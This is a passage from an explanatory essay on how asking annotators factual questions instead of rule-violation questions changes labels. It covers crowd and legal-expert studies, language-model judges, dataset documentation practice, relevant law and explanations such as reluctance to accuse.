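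The same arithmetic gives the number of normative labels needed to do better than an unlimited supply of factual ones. Suppose the school asks m people whether the lunch breaks the rule and uses the average of their answers as its score. The expected squared distance between that average and n is n(1 − n)/m. For this lunch and six people, it is 0.24/6, or 0.04, the same error that any number of factual labels would leave. With seven or more people, the expected error is smaller with the rule question. A real model also learns from similar lunches, so six is not a general recommendation, but the calculation makes the finding about removing up to 95% of the data less surprising.

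If the gap were only 5 points, however, the error left by factual labels would be 0.0025, and the school would need more than 96 answers to improve on it. When the gap is small, a team with a large, free factual dataset may reasonably prefer to reuse it. *Predicting with Proxies* (2018) describes the same trade-off in other kinds of prediction, where data on a related outcome are plentiful but biased and data on the true outcome are scarce. Using both kinds of label, for instance by fine-tuning on a few normative ones, may be better than using either alone.

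The measured gaps set a minimum for the extra squared error, because the average of the squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. For meals and dogs, an average gap of 15 to 20 points implies an extra squared error of at least 0.0225. For clothing and comments, the average gap is below 8 points, so the minimum is below 0.0064.

These formulas also show a difference between factual labels and label noise that comparing accuracy does not. Suppose 20% of the normative labels are flipped at random, in both directions. The share of "violation" labels for the example lunch rises from 0.4 to 0.44, and with 40% flipped it rises to 0.48. The share stays below one half, so a model trained on enough noisy data will still give the majority's verdict. With factual labels the share is 0.6, which is above one half, so collecting more of them only makes the model more certain of the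 wrong verdict.

### Limits of the experiment

The annotators were all crowd workers in two countries. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that such workers may vary less than other people in how they label, because of the tasks they usually see on the site. A school inspector or a professional moderator has training, colleagues to consult and past decisions to follow, and any of these could widen or remove the gap.

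The rules were short and invented, and the annotators' answers had no consequences for real people. Real codes have exceptions, definitions and a history of enforcement, which would presumably give people who know the rule more reasons to depart from a literal reading. But definitions could also make the two groups' judgements more similar, since an official who knows that "large" means over 25 kilograms has less discretion than somebody who has to guess.

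The choice of items probably matters most to the size of the effect. The researchers selected items from large samples, keeping those in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present. Their averages describe only these items, and everyday material may contain far fewer doubtful cases. If one tray in ten at a canteen resembles their meals, with a gap of 20 points, and the other nine are obvious to everybody, the average gap is only 2 points. That could still matter to a caterer, because the doubtful trays are the ones worth arguing about, but nobody should expect a deployed system to flag 20 points too many of all the trays it checks.

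The models were small even by the standards of 2023, and a developer can now give a language model the rule in its instructions and ask for a verdict, without training it on labels for that rule. The measured losses of accuracy are therefore less useful to a team today. The models' size doesn't weaken the mathematical argument, because a larger model trained on the same factual labels would only reproduce d(x) more faithfully.

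Zewe also suggests in MIT News that a model trained on factual labels might judge too strictly whether a person is likely to reoffend, which could raise bail or lengthen sentences. The experiment doesn't show this, because its annotators judged whether a visible feature broke a rule, while a prediction of reoffending is a forecast that later events can confirm or refute.

### Evidence from legally trained annotators

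Zewe reported in 2023 that the researchers wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors or lawyers. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a replication, or a direct replication with current AI models. The closest evidence from experts comes from hate speech research, in which people with legal training reconsidered posts that other annotators had labelled.

Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech According to the Law*, took 100 English tweets that crowd workers had labelled hateful. They asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law whether each tweet could be prosecuted in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. All three said yes to 4 tweets under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under British law. For about half the tweets or more, depending on the country, none of them said yes.

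In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) had ten law students compare posts with 11 definitions from Canadian criminal law, human rights codes and social media policies. At least three students judged each post, and the majority decided. The posts included 418 comments with toxicity scores above one half from CivilComments, which Balagopalan and colleagues also used. The students found that 10 of these comments fell under at least one definition.

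These differences are far larger than anything in the 2023 experiment, but they don't measure the same thing. The crowd workers and the lawyers answered different kinds of question, but they also applied different standards. According to Korre and colleagues, the main legal test was whether a tweet incited violence against a group, and a tweet can be hateful without doing so. Luo and colleagues discuss a post that asks how anybody could lend money to a person who "can be deported at will", which they call discrimination but not hate speech in law. Even consistent annotators would label it differently under the two definitions.

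The law students weren't always more lenient than the original labels. In a sample of 20 posts from the HateXplain dataset, the original labels marked 8 as hateful and the students found 10 violations. In another sample of 20, from a dataset of implicit hate speech, the original labels marked 9 as hateful and the students found no violations. The studies therefore show that a team can't reuse "toxic" or "hateful" as a stand-in for "illegal", but they can't show how lawyers would answer if the factual question matched the rule exactly.

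Korre and colleagues also describe a German dataset that gives one reason to prefer factual labels. Zufall and colleagues, who built it, broke the legal question into parts, such as which group a post targeted and what it did to that group. Measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.52 to 0.70 on the parts but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable. Direct verdicts may therefore need more annotators per item to give a stable average, which adds to their cost. The three experts in the later study each needed about 10 hours for their 100 tweets, including time spent reading the laws.

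### Evidence from current AI models

Developers now use language models to apply rules that people used to apply, so it matters whether these models also answer differently when the question changes. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far. The researchers gave six models 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, along with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. In one version, a model received all 57 rules and judged the exchange as a whole. In the other, it judged each rule in a separate request, and the researchers counted a violation if it found any rule broken.

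The models were more lenient when they saw all the rules together than when they saw each rule alone. In one exchange, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the full list. Across the six models, the two methods gave conflicting results on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges with two rules, and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

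Some of this conflict could come from the arithmetic of "any of three", since 57 separate judgements give 57 chances of a false alarm, but that can't explain why verdicts on single rules also changed. Depending on the model, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, and nearly all shifts were towards leniency. When a model listed its verdict on every rule in one response, its overall verdict almost always followed from the list. The models were therefore combining their answers correctly but interpreting individual rules differently.

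This resembles the human result, in which people who saw the whole code also reported fewer individual features. It isn't a replication, because both versions asked whether something broke a rule rather than asking a plain factual question. Still, the finding casts doubt on the assumption that a judge answers a small question the same way regardless of context, and the case for reusing factual labels depends on that assumption too.

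Showing a model the rule doesn't guarantee that it will judge as people do. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' verdicts, like people's, depended on both the wording of a rule and its purpose, even when the researchers changed the instructions. But in *PROBE* (2026), a paper on checking whether AI agents follow policies, human annotators found violations in 20% of 207 cases, while a language-model judge found them in 77%. The judge raised 121 false alarms and missed only 4 violations. Two of the paper's authors supplied the human labels and agreed on all but one of the cases they examined, so human disagreement can't account for the gap.

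Researchers still build verdicts from factual answers. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) had GPT-4.1 score texts from 0 to 10 on six factors, such as offensive wording and practical detail, without seeing the moderation rules. They used formulas to turn the scores into "safe" or "unsafe" verdicts under three separate criteria, then used these verdicts to grade four other models. They chose cutoffs so that a single mildly offensive word wouldn't count, which builds in some of the leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues found in people who knew the rule. On one moderation dataset, the constructed verdicts matched versions of the original human labels 86%, 75% and 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore call their labels an approximation, and they had people check a sample.

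A team that can't afford to collect all its training labels in the deployment setting can still collect its test labels there. Balagopalan and colleagues call this the simplest step a model's users can take. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes an online platform that does so. A language model labels each sampled post using a description of the policy. The platform publishes measurements for that policy only once the model's labels are close enough to those of its policy specialists. It repeats the comparison on fresh examples in case the policy or the posts have changed.

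Such a test can be inexpensive. If the $5,944 that Balagopalan and colleagues paid for meal labels covered all three groups, one person's answers about one meal cost about 5 cents. At that rate, a school district could have 20 people each apply its rule to 600 lunches for roughly $600. It could then measure how often a classifier trained on somebody else's factual labels disagrees with their judgements.

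## The case for documenting what annotators were asked

Before a team can decide whether it needs new labels, it has to know which question the old ones answer, because the same item can correctly have different labels for different questions. Someone keeping a food diary labels a photograph of breaded chicken as fried, while a school inspector looking at the same photograph decides that the chicken doesn't break the rule against fried food. They may both be right, but without documentation, someone who receives their answers as a column of ones and zeros can't tell which question each person answered.

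Suppose a company downloads two files of lunch photographs, each with a column headed "fried". In one file 60% of the entries are 1, and in the other 45%. The difference could come from the questions, the lunches or the annotators. With only one file, the company would have nothing to compare. As with the lunch inspector, a test on held-back data wouldn't reveal that the annotators had answered a different question from the company's. Unless the company pays for new labels, it can find this out only if the people who collected the old ones recorded what they asked.

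Column names are a poor substitute for a record of what annotators were asked. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that supposedly distinguished criminals from other people by their faces. The "criminal" photographs were prison mugshots, and the others came from professional networking profiles. Bergstrom and West argued that the model had learned to detect smiles, since people seldom smile in mugshots. They could make that argument because they knew where the photographs came from.

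Both sides of the dispute over factual labels need a record of what annotators were asked. A team that plans to apply the rule afterwards must know that its labels are factual answers rather than judgements about whether a rule was violated. If a team wants those judgements, it must know which rule the annotators were shown.

### Recording beliefs or applying one guideline

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that dataset creators should choose between two kinds of labels before collecting any, and tell users which they chose. In the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own beliefs, so the dataset works as a detailed survey of those beliefs. In the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief set out in written guidelines, even if they disagree with it. A researcher studying how people differ over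 hate speech needs descriptive labels, while an engineer enforcing a platform's content policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues say that most creators of text datasets had not specified a paradigm, so their labels neither surveyed annotators' beliefs well nor applied one belief consistently.

The word "descriptive" is a trap here. A descriptive label answers a factual question, whereas the descriptive paradigm concerns whose standard the annotator uses.

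Someone reusing a dataset needs to know the annotation paradigm to interpret disagreement between annotators. Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a post hateful. If they were asked for their own beliefs, the split may reflect a real difference of opinion, which a majority vote would erase, or mistakes by some annotators, and it is hard to tell which. If they were asked to apply one guideline, either somebody misapplied it or the guideline is unclear, and the dataset's creators can try to fix the problem.

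Both approaches take a lot of work to do well. A representative survey needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators for each item, and one team collected labels from 641 people for only 15 posts. Good guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn. The Facebook guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages, and even long guidelines leave gaps that annotators must fill with their own judgement.

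To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own belief | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Full guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
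| Short definition | The same question, with a brief definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Like Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance. If P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Solving for C using the first row gives a chance agreement of about 0.67. It is that high because roughly four in five answers fell in the same category. The observed agreement of 73.9% is therefore less than seven points above chance.

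For anyone writing documentation, the most useful result is the low agreement among the annotators given the short definition. They answered the same question as the group with full guidelines, but they agreed with one another no more than the people who gave their personal feelings did, and these two groups disagreed about much the same posts. Documentation has to include the guidelines as well as the question, because a record of the question alone would make two very different sets of labels look alike.

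The effect is probably smaller for ordinary material than in the experiment, because the researchers chose posts that had already split an earlier set of annotators two to one. The experiment also measured consistency but not strictness, and a group can agree almost perfectly while being much harsher or much more lenient than the people whose judgement a model is meant to reproduce.

In an appendix, Röttger and colleagues tried to classify 11 published datasets of hate speech and other abuse from what the creators had disclosed. They could place nine closer to one paradigm or the other, but not the remaining two. One of those two had 11 criteria for hate speech, but they included a subjective one, whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. Some creators never stated that they wanted personal opinions, but this was obvious from their prompts. This suggests that publishing the exact wording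 is more useful than declaring a paradigm, since a reader can work out the paradigm from the wording but not the reverse.

Bhandari (2023), in *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, recommends doing both. The paper's example is a dataset whose annotators said whether, in their own opinion, a text was hateful towards sexual minorities. They would mark some implicit hostility as hateful, so a developer couldn't use the labels to train a moderation system meant to catch only explicit attacks. A developer who can read the annotation guidelines can see this before training.

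Balagopalan and colleagues reply that both of these paradigms are descriptive in their sense of the word, because annotators are asked whether a post is hateful, not whether it violates a content policy. This distinction is separate from whether annotators consult their feelings or a manual, so combining the two gives four different questions that annotators could be asked about a lunch. The boundary between a description and a violation seems thin for hate speech, since a post that "meets the criteria" is effectively a violation on a platform that bans hate speech.

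| | Annotators use their own standard | Annotators apply a written standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual question | Would you call this meal fried? | Does this meal meet the manual's definition of fried? |
| Rule question | Do you think this meal breaks the rule against fried food? | Under the inspection manual, does this meal break the rule? |

The people who judged violations in the 2023 experiment were closest to the lower left cell, because they had a short code but no manual defining its terms. Documentation that mentions only "factual labels" or only "expert guidelines" omits half of this information.

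### Keeping the guideline behind each label

Users can learn from published guidelines what annotators should have done, but not which guideline decided a particular label. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) propose collecting that information instead of the label. Annotators see a numbered list of guidelines, but not the final categories, and mark the guidelines that apply to each item. The researchers then use a fixed table to convert each marked guideline into a category.

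Suppose the guidelines for lunch photographs include "has a battered or breaded coating" and "contains chips or crisps", and the table converts both into "fried". A later user who doesn't count breaded food as fried, because many kitchens bake it, can change one line of the table and recompute the labels. This would be impossible if the dataset recorded only "fried", since that label could have come from either guideline.

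Ruggeri and colleagues tried this with four annotators, who judged whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. Each pair labelled the same 200 sentences in two batches. One pair chose a category directly, and the other marked which of 12 guidelines applied.

| | Direct labels | Guidelines marked first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the category, first batch (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
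| Agreement on the category, second batch | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Agreement on the guideline, first and second batch | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

In 115 cases, the pair who marked guidelines disagreed about which ones applied, but in 66 of these their choices still led to the same category. Ordinary labels would have hidden those 66 disagreements. The pair who labelled directly reported that they consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences and otherwise relied more on their own criteria, which ordinary labels wouldn't show either. So even when a dataset comes with excellent guidelines, a user can't assume that the annotators followed them.

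These agreement figures are very rough, with only two people per method, but the difference in time is large enough to take seriously. For the same money, a team would get about 40 items with guidelines attached instead of 100 with plain labels.

Guideline-centred annotation records factual labelling very well, but it doesn't turn factual labels into verdicts. If the final categories are "violation" and "no violation", the method produces constructed judgements, because annotators mark features without knowing that a verdict depends on them. Ruggeri and colleagues hide the categories on purpose, so that annotators can't pick a category first and then look for a guideline to justify it. Balagopalan and colleagues asked for a verdict together with its reasons, and their results suggest that hiding the verdict would itself change the answers.

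It also gives creators a reason to publish their guidelines, since users couldn't interpret the labels without them. Ruggeri and colleagues warn against training one model on several datasets that use the same category names but have incompatible guidelines. A developer who merges three "hate speech" datasets can make this mistake without noticing if none came with guidelines.

### What a datasheet covers

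Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) proposed the best-known format for dataset documentation in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a list of questions that a dataset's creators answer in prose, from why they made the dataset to who will maintain it. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

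Several of the questions matter for reuse. Creators explain the intended purpose and task, describe the label attached to each item, and state who collected the data and how much they were paid. They report how they processed or labelled the data and whether they kept the raw version, which for a labelled dataset could include each annotator's separate answers. They also consider whether anything about the collection or labelling might affect future uses, and name tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

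However, none of the questions is directly about the wording that annotators saw. Under the 2020 list, creators whose data concern people should reproduce the exact notice those people received and the exact terms they consented to, but for labels a description is enough. A creator could answer every question honestly, write "annotators marked each meal as fried or not", and still leave readers unsure whether the annotators had been told about a school rule.

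Balagopalan and colleagues want anyone who produces a dataset or a model to disclose the labelling prompts and say which uses in judging rule violations it is suited to. They say the producer of a model trained on factual labels should at least say so, describe the test set, and warn that the model may do worse at judging violations. They advise users to request any of this information that is missing.

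A short entry like the following would have been enough for the food diary photographs that were later used for a lunch inspector. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | To help a food diary app estimate what its users eat |
| Exact question | "Is this meal fried?" Annotators could answer yes or no. |
| Guidelines | None. Annotators used their own idea of "fried". |
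| What annotators saw | The photograph only. We did not mention schools, rules or penalties. |
| Annotators | Three crowd workers for each photograph, all in Canada |
| Answers released | All three, with an anonymous number for each worker |
| Suitable uses | Estimating how many meals people would describe as fried |
| Unsuitable uses | Deciding whether a meal or a caterer has broken a rule, unless you first test the model against people who apply that rule |
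| Test set | 5,000 held-back photographs with answers to the same question. Accuracy on these measures agreement with descriptions, not with verdicts. |

Documenting what annotators were asked takes perhaps half an hour if the team still has its task page, and much longer if the student who designed it has left. When a language model does the labelling, the exact question is already in the code, so the team has little excuse for not publishing it.

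The company's engineers would have learned from the entry that their "violation" column was their own inference. The school district would not necessarily have seen this warning. For the district to see it, the company would have to repeat it in the model's documentation and would lose some sales by doing so.

Gebru and colleagues write that dataset creators can't anticipate every use, and that a datasheet doesn't prove that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, although it may contain enough information to show that they don't. The group that built the food diary had no reason to think of lunch inspectors. Recording the exact question annotators were asked is therefore more dependable than warning against such a use, because later readers can judge from the question whether the labels suit a use that nobody foresaw.

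### What creators record in practice

Published papers often leave out basic facts about labelling. Geiger and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across many fields, and had a team search each one for details of how the data was labelled. Of the 103 papers that used human labels, 58 relied entirely on labels somebody else had collected, and 45 appeared to include new ones. Of these 45, 26 identified the kind of people who did the labelling, 23 gave some information about the instructions labellers received, 14 indicated whether more than one person had labelled each item, and 5 linked to the data.

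Of the 45 papers, 22 gave no information about what the annotators had been told. An earlier audit of papers that used Twitter data, *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), had similar results. About 75% of the papers with new labels gave some information about who the annotators were, and 11% released the dataset.

These papers mostly predate the first draft of the datasheets proposal, which circulated in March 2018, so they show earlier practice and can't tell us whether the proposal worked. Some teams may also have put the instructions in an online repository. But the audit also showed how easily a reader can miss a record that does exist. When Geiger's team first checked for formal instructions, all the readers gave the same answer for only 47.5% of papers. Most such disagreements arose because one reader had found a detail that another had overlooked, even though the readers were trained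 and were looking for it.

A dataset card, the description on a dataset's download page, is easier to find. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing datasets and models, as of March 2023. Only 30.9% had a card with any text on it. The share in July 2022 was 28.5% (1,925 of 6,758 datasets), calculated from figures in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). The documented share hardly changed in those eight months, although the number of datasets more than tripled.

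The datasets that people use are better documented. Datasets with a written card accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded of these, 86.0% had something in all five sections that the Hugging Face community recommends, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may give popular datasets more attention, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

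But in the 100 most popular cards, the description and structure of the dataset took up about 70% of the text, while the section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, took up 2.1%. Yang and colleagues also found consistently little text about how the data were created, the part of the template that includes the annotation process. They counted a section as complete if it had the right heading and some text under it, so even a complete card may not contain the question that annotators answered.

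Dataset creators seem to approve of datasheets but rarely write them. *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts the format for medical data, reports that the original proposal had 574 citations by then, but only a few of the citing papers had produced a datasheet. Gebru and colleagues had predicted some of the reasons. Writing a datasheet takes time, it may expose a company to legal risk, and creators will probably do it only if it fits the way they already work.

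Knowing what to write is also difficult. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions from the datasheet list and often struggled to supply what someone unfamiliar with their data would need. This is a particular danger for labelling questions, because the people who wrote "Is this meal fried?" know they weren't asking whether the meal broke a rule, and may not think that worth mentioning.

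In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 publications about tools for documenting datasets and describe adoption as stagnant despite the rapid growth in the number of tools. They found that designers tended to build general tools around their own needs and put off connecting them with existing systems. Every tool, even the automated ones, created extra work for individuals. The researchers conclude that institutions should take responsibility for documentation, which seems right to me. A tired graduate student has good reason to leave out the annotation prompts, but a conference or a download site can refuse a dataset without them.

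### Whether engineers act on documentation

A record prevents misuse only if somebody reads it and changes their plans as a result. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested the first condition. She gave 23 engineers a sample of face photographs and a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour in its shops. The engineers had about 25 minutes to work out whether and how to use the photographs, while thinking aloud. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 of them, chosen at random.

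About 89% of the photographs in the sample appeared to show white people and 71% appeared to show men, so a model trained on them might misidentify other customers more often. The engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and they relied heavily on the datasheet when working out the details.

This is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and the datasheet stated that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male. The result shows that engineers can take in an explicit warning, but not that they would spot a mismatch the datasheet's writer had not foreseen, such as a factual question behind a column headed "violation". The engineers also didn't have to spend money or miss a deadline because of what they noticed. Nobody seems to have run the most relevant experiment, which would involve giving only some engineers the exact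 labelling question and counting how many in each group decide to collect new labels.

In 2022, Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a dataset in which each entry contains two versions of a conversation with a chatbot. An annotator marked the more helpful or less harmful version as "chosen". The label therefore means only that a reply was better than the alternative, and both replies could be bad when somebody was trying to provoke the chatbot. The dataset card says that the data are for training preference models, which score replies, and not for supervised training, in which a chatbot learns to imitate the examples. It warns that supervised training on the data is likely to produce harmful models.

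Some researchers have fine-tuned models on the chosen replies anyway. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did so in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which describes a widely used method for training on preferences, because they had no suitable starting model for this dataset. They then trained the model further on the comparisons, which is closer to the intended use, and they were running a research comparison rather than releasing a product. They may also have understood the risk and accepted it. Their example shows that a warning does little to deter people when the data are free, well known and convenient, though it can't show how often people ignore the card.

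### What the law requires

Balagopalan and colleagues think regulation may be necessary to overcome the incentive to reuse cheap labels. The closest existing rule is Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets standards for the data behind "high-risk" systems. Providers must examine where the data came from, how they collected and labelled them, and what they assume the data measure and represent. For personal data, they must also consider the original purpose of collection. The data must reflect the particular setting in which the system will operate, as far as the system's intended purpose requires.

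The duty to state assumptions is the most useful of these for repurposed labels. A provider that relabels "fried" as "violation" assumes that a description shows whether a rule was broken, and Article 10 gives it a reason to write down that assumption and check it. The Act's list of technical documents also mentions datasheets and labelling procedures. But providers prepare these documents mainly for regulators, and Article 10 doesn't oblige whoever published the original dataset to reveal what annotators saw.

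The Act also covers only some of the suspected cases of repurposing. Its high-risk uses include detecting forbidden behaviour during exams and monitoring workers' behaviour, which would probably include helmet checks on a building site. The list doesn't include school lunches or ordinary moderation of online comments. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these data duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

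According to Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues, California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish the general composition, provenance and processing of their training data when they release a model. The law applies to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar material), so it would not cover a classifier that only marks lunches as violations. For labelled datasets, developers must describe the types of labels. A company could comply by reporting that its photographs carry the labels "fried" and "sweet", without disclosing the question annotators were asked.

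## Why people answer the factual question and the rule question differently

Good documentation records which question annotators answered, but not why a different question would have produced different answers. The reason affects what a later team should do. If people who see a school's meal rule answer differently only because they know more about the setting, the team could describe the setting and keep asking factual questions. Describing the setting won't help if the difference arises because people hesitate to accuse anyone on thin evidence.

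Disagreement about vague words can't be the whole reason the two groups of annotators answer differently. People differ over what counts as a large dog, but Balagopalan and colleagues point out that this should affect both groups equally. They tested three other explanations.

### Context, wording and order

People who see a dress code learn the setting in which the clothes will be judged, which the plain factual question leaves out. An outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but very little for a night out with friends. To test whether this caused the gap, the researchers gave their third group of annotators the factual questions with a hint that the answers would help to evaluate whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces", or whether comments were "respectful".

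These annotators still answered differently from the people who judged violations in all four settings. For meals and dogs, where the original gap was largest, the hint made no statistically significant difference to the factual answers (P = 0.22 and P = 0.08, when the usual threshold is below 0.05). For comments, the hint raised the share on which the factual answers differed significantly from the verdicts from about 4% to 10%.

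This is good evidence that background information is not the main cause, although the result for dogs is consistent with a small effect. The hints were also vague. Annotators who read them knew that somebody would evaluate the meal, but not that a rule forbade anything or that their answers would count as an accusation.

The word "violation" might also make people less willing to say that an item breaks a rule. Psychologists have found that people choose differently depending on whether the same gamble is described as a loss or a gain. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore asked some annotators whether items complied with the code instead of whether they violated it. The change made no significant difference on a representative subsample.

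This result is also evidence against a simple habit of answering yes, at least among the people who saw the rule, because "yes" meant a violation in one version and no violation in the other. But none of the three checks reversed the factual questions. Confirming a feature always counted towards a violation, so people inclined to agree with survey questions would have produced extra violations in the factual group. A reversed question, such as "Is this dog small or medium-sized?", would have tested this.

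The last check tested whether the order of the questions mattered, since people sometimes form a verdict first and then adjust their view of the facts to fit it. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a classic study in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant committed the act. In their own subsample, however, annotators who marked the features before giving a verdict were not significantly harsher or more lenient than those who gave the verdict first. Leniency therefore doesn't seem to result from fitting the facts to a verdict already made. But both groups had read the code, so the check doesn't test whether people look at a dog differently once they know the consequences of calling it large.

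### The cost of a false accusation

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that people who knew the rule tended to give close calls the benefit of the doubt. They suggest that the two kinds of mistake feel different because wrongly reporting a violation may harm another person, while wrongly calling a meal fried only misdescribes it. They offer this as one interpretation, and they did not vary the consequences of a mistake or ask annotators about them.

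A short calculation shows how such a concern would produce a gap. Suppose an annotator thinks that a piece of chicken is fried with probability p. Saying yes is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and saying no is a mistake with probability p. If a wrong yes costs A and a wrong no costs B, the expected costs are (1 − p)A for yes and pB for no. Yes is the cheaper answer when

p > A / (A + B)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the annotator should say yes when they are more than 50% sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold rises to two-thirds. Suppose 20 people look at the chicken, and 9 are more than two-thirds sure that it is fried, 3 are between 50% and two-thirds sure, and 8 are less than 50% sure. When asked only whether the chicken is fried, 12 say yes. When asked whether it breaks the rule, the 3 in the middle say no, even though they are as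 sure as before that the chicken is fried, so only 9 say yes.

The table shows the gap that would follow if every level of confidence from 0 to 100% were equally common.

| Cost of a wrong yes, relative to a wrong no | Threshold for saying yes | Resulting gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 0 points |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 10 points |
| 2 times | 67% | 17 points |
| 3 times | 75% | 25 points |

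So a false accusation would need to seem only about twice as bad to produce a gap like the one for meals and dogs. This makes the explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence that annotators thought this way. They were labelling photographs for a few cents each, and no caterer or dog owner would suffer from their answers, so any caution about accusing people would have to be a habit they had learned elsewhere.

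If this explanation is right, the gap should be largest for doubtful items, because a higher threshold would not change the answer of someone who is 99% sure. The two groups did differ most often on contested photographs of meals, but they were no more likely to differ on contested comments than on other comments.

It also implies that the gap should reverse when a missed violation is the worse mistake. Suppose a school bans nuts because one pupil has a severe allergy, and the annotator thinks missing a nut is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold then falls to 10%, so someone who is only 30% sure that a biscuit contains nuts should report it. Researchers could test this by telling some annotators that a flagged caterer will lose a contract, and others that a missed violation could put a child in hospital. All four codes in the 2023 experiment concerned fairly minor matters, so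 the results can't show whether a rule question makes people lenient in general.

The threshold could also move when annotators have no doubt about the facts. An annotator may see that a third of the tray is fried and still have to decide whether that is "a significant amount". People may require more fried food before they call the amount significant if doing so means the tray fails. They would then be applying a stricter meaning of "significant" rather than trying to avoid a mistake. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody asked annotators how sure they were.

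### Excusing people who broke a rule

People sometimes deny that somebody broke a rule even after agreeing on every fact that proves it. *Excuse Validation* (Turri and Blouw, 2015) presents stories about people who broke a rule through no fault of their own. In one, Doreen checks her speedometer and it shows 55 miles per hour, which is the speed limit, but the speedometer is faulty and she is driving at 60.

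The first experiment had 153 participants, who each read one of five such stories. Turri and Blouw excluded anyone who got the facts wrong, so everyone left who had read about Doreen had correctly stated both the limit and her speed. Even so, only about half of all participants agreed that the person had in any sense acted incorrectly, and 92% said the person shouldn't be criticised. When the researchers asked another 150 people whether the person broke the rules, 56% said yes.

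The excuse had to be specific. In another experiment, a chess player took 45 seconds over a move when the tournament allowed 30. Some participants read only this, while others also read that he believed, sincerely believed or had been tricked into believing that he had 60 seconds. In every version, at least 95% said he broke the rules.

Turri and Blouw think that people who say an unintentional rule-breaker did not break the rules are trying to avoid implying criticism. When participants could choose between "unintentionally broke the rules" and "did not break the rules", 91% chose the first. In an experiment with 71 people, the most common pair of answers was contradictory: that a ship's technician did not break the rules, and that he unintentionally broke them. The amount of harm made no clear difference. When the technician's wrong signal started a war, 49% said that he broke the rules,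 compared with 41% when it only caused extra office work.

Turri, in a later paper also titled *Excuse Validation*, gave similar stories to 329 Americans and Koreans. 46.8% said that the person broke the rule and 68.7% that the person broke it unintentionally, with no significant difference between the two countries. It is hard to explain why nearly a third rejected even the claim that the person broke the rule unintentionally if people say no only to avoid implying criticism. Turri proposes that some people want to seem firm about rules but don't want to seem insensitive, and that they resolve this conflict by deciding that nobody broke a rule.

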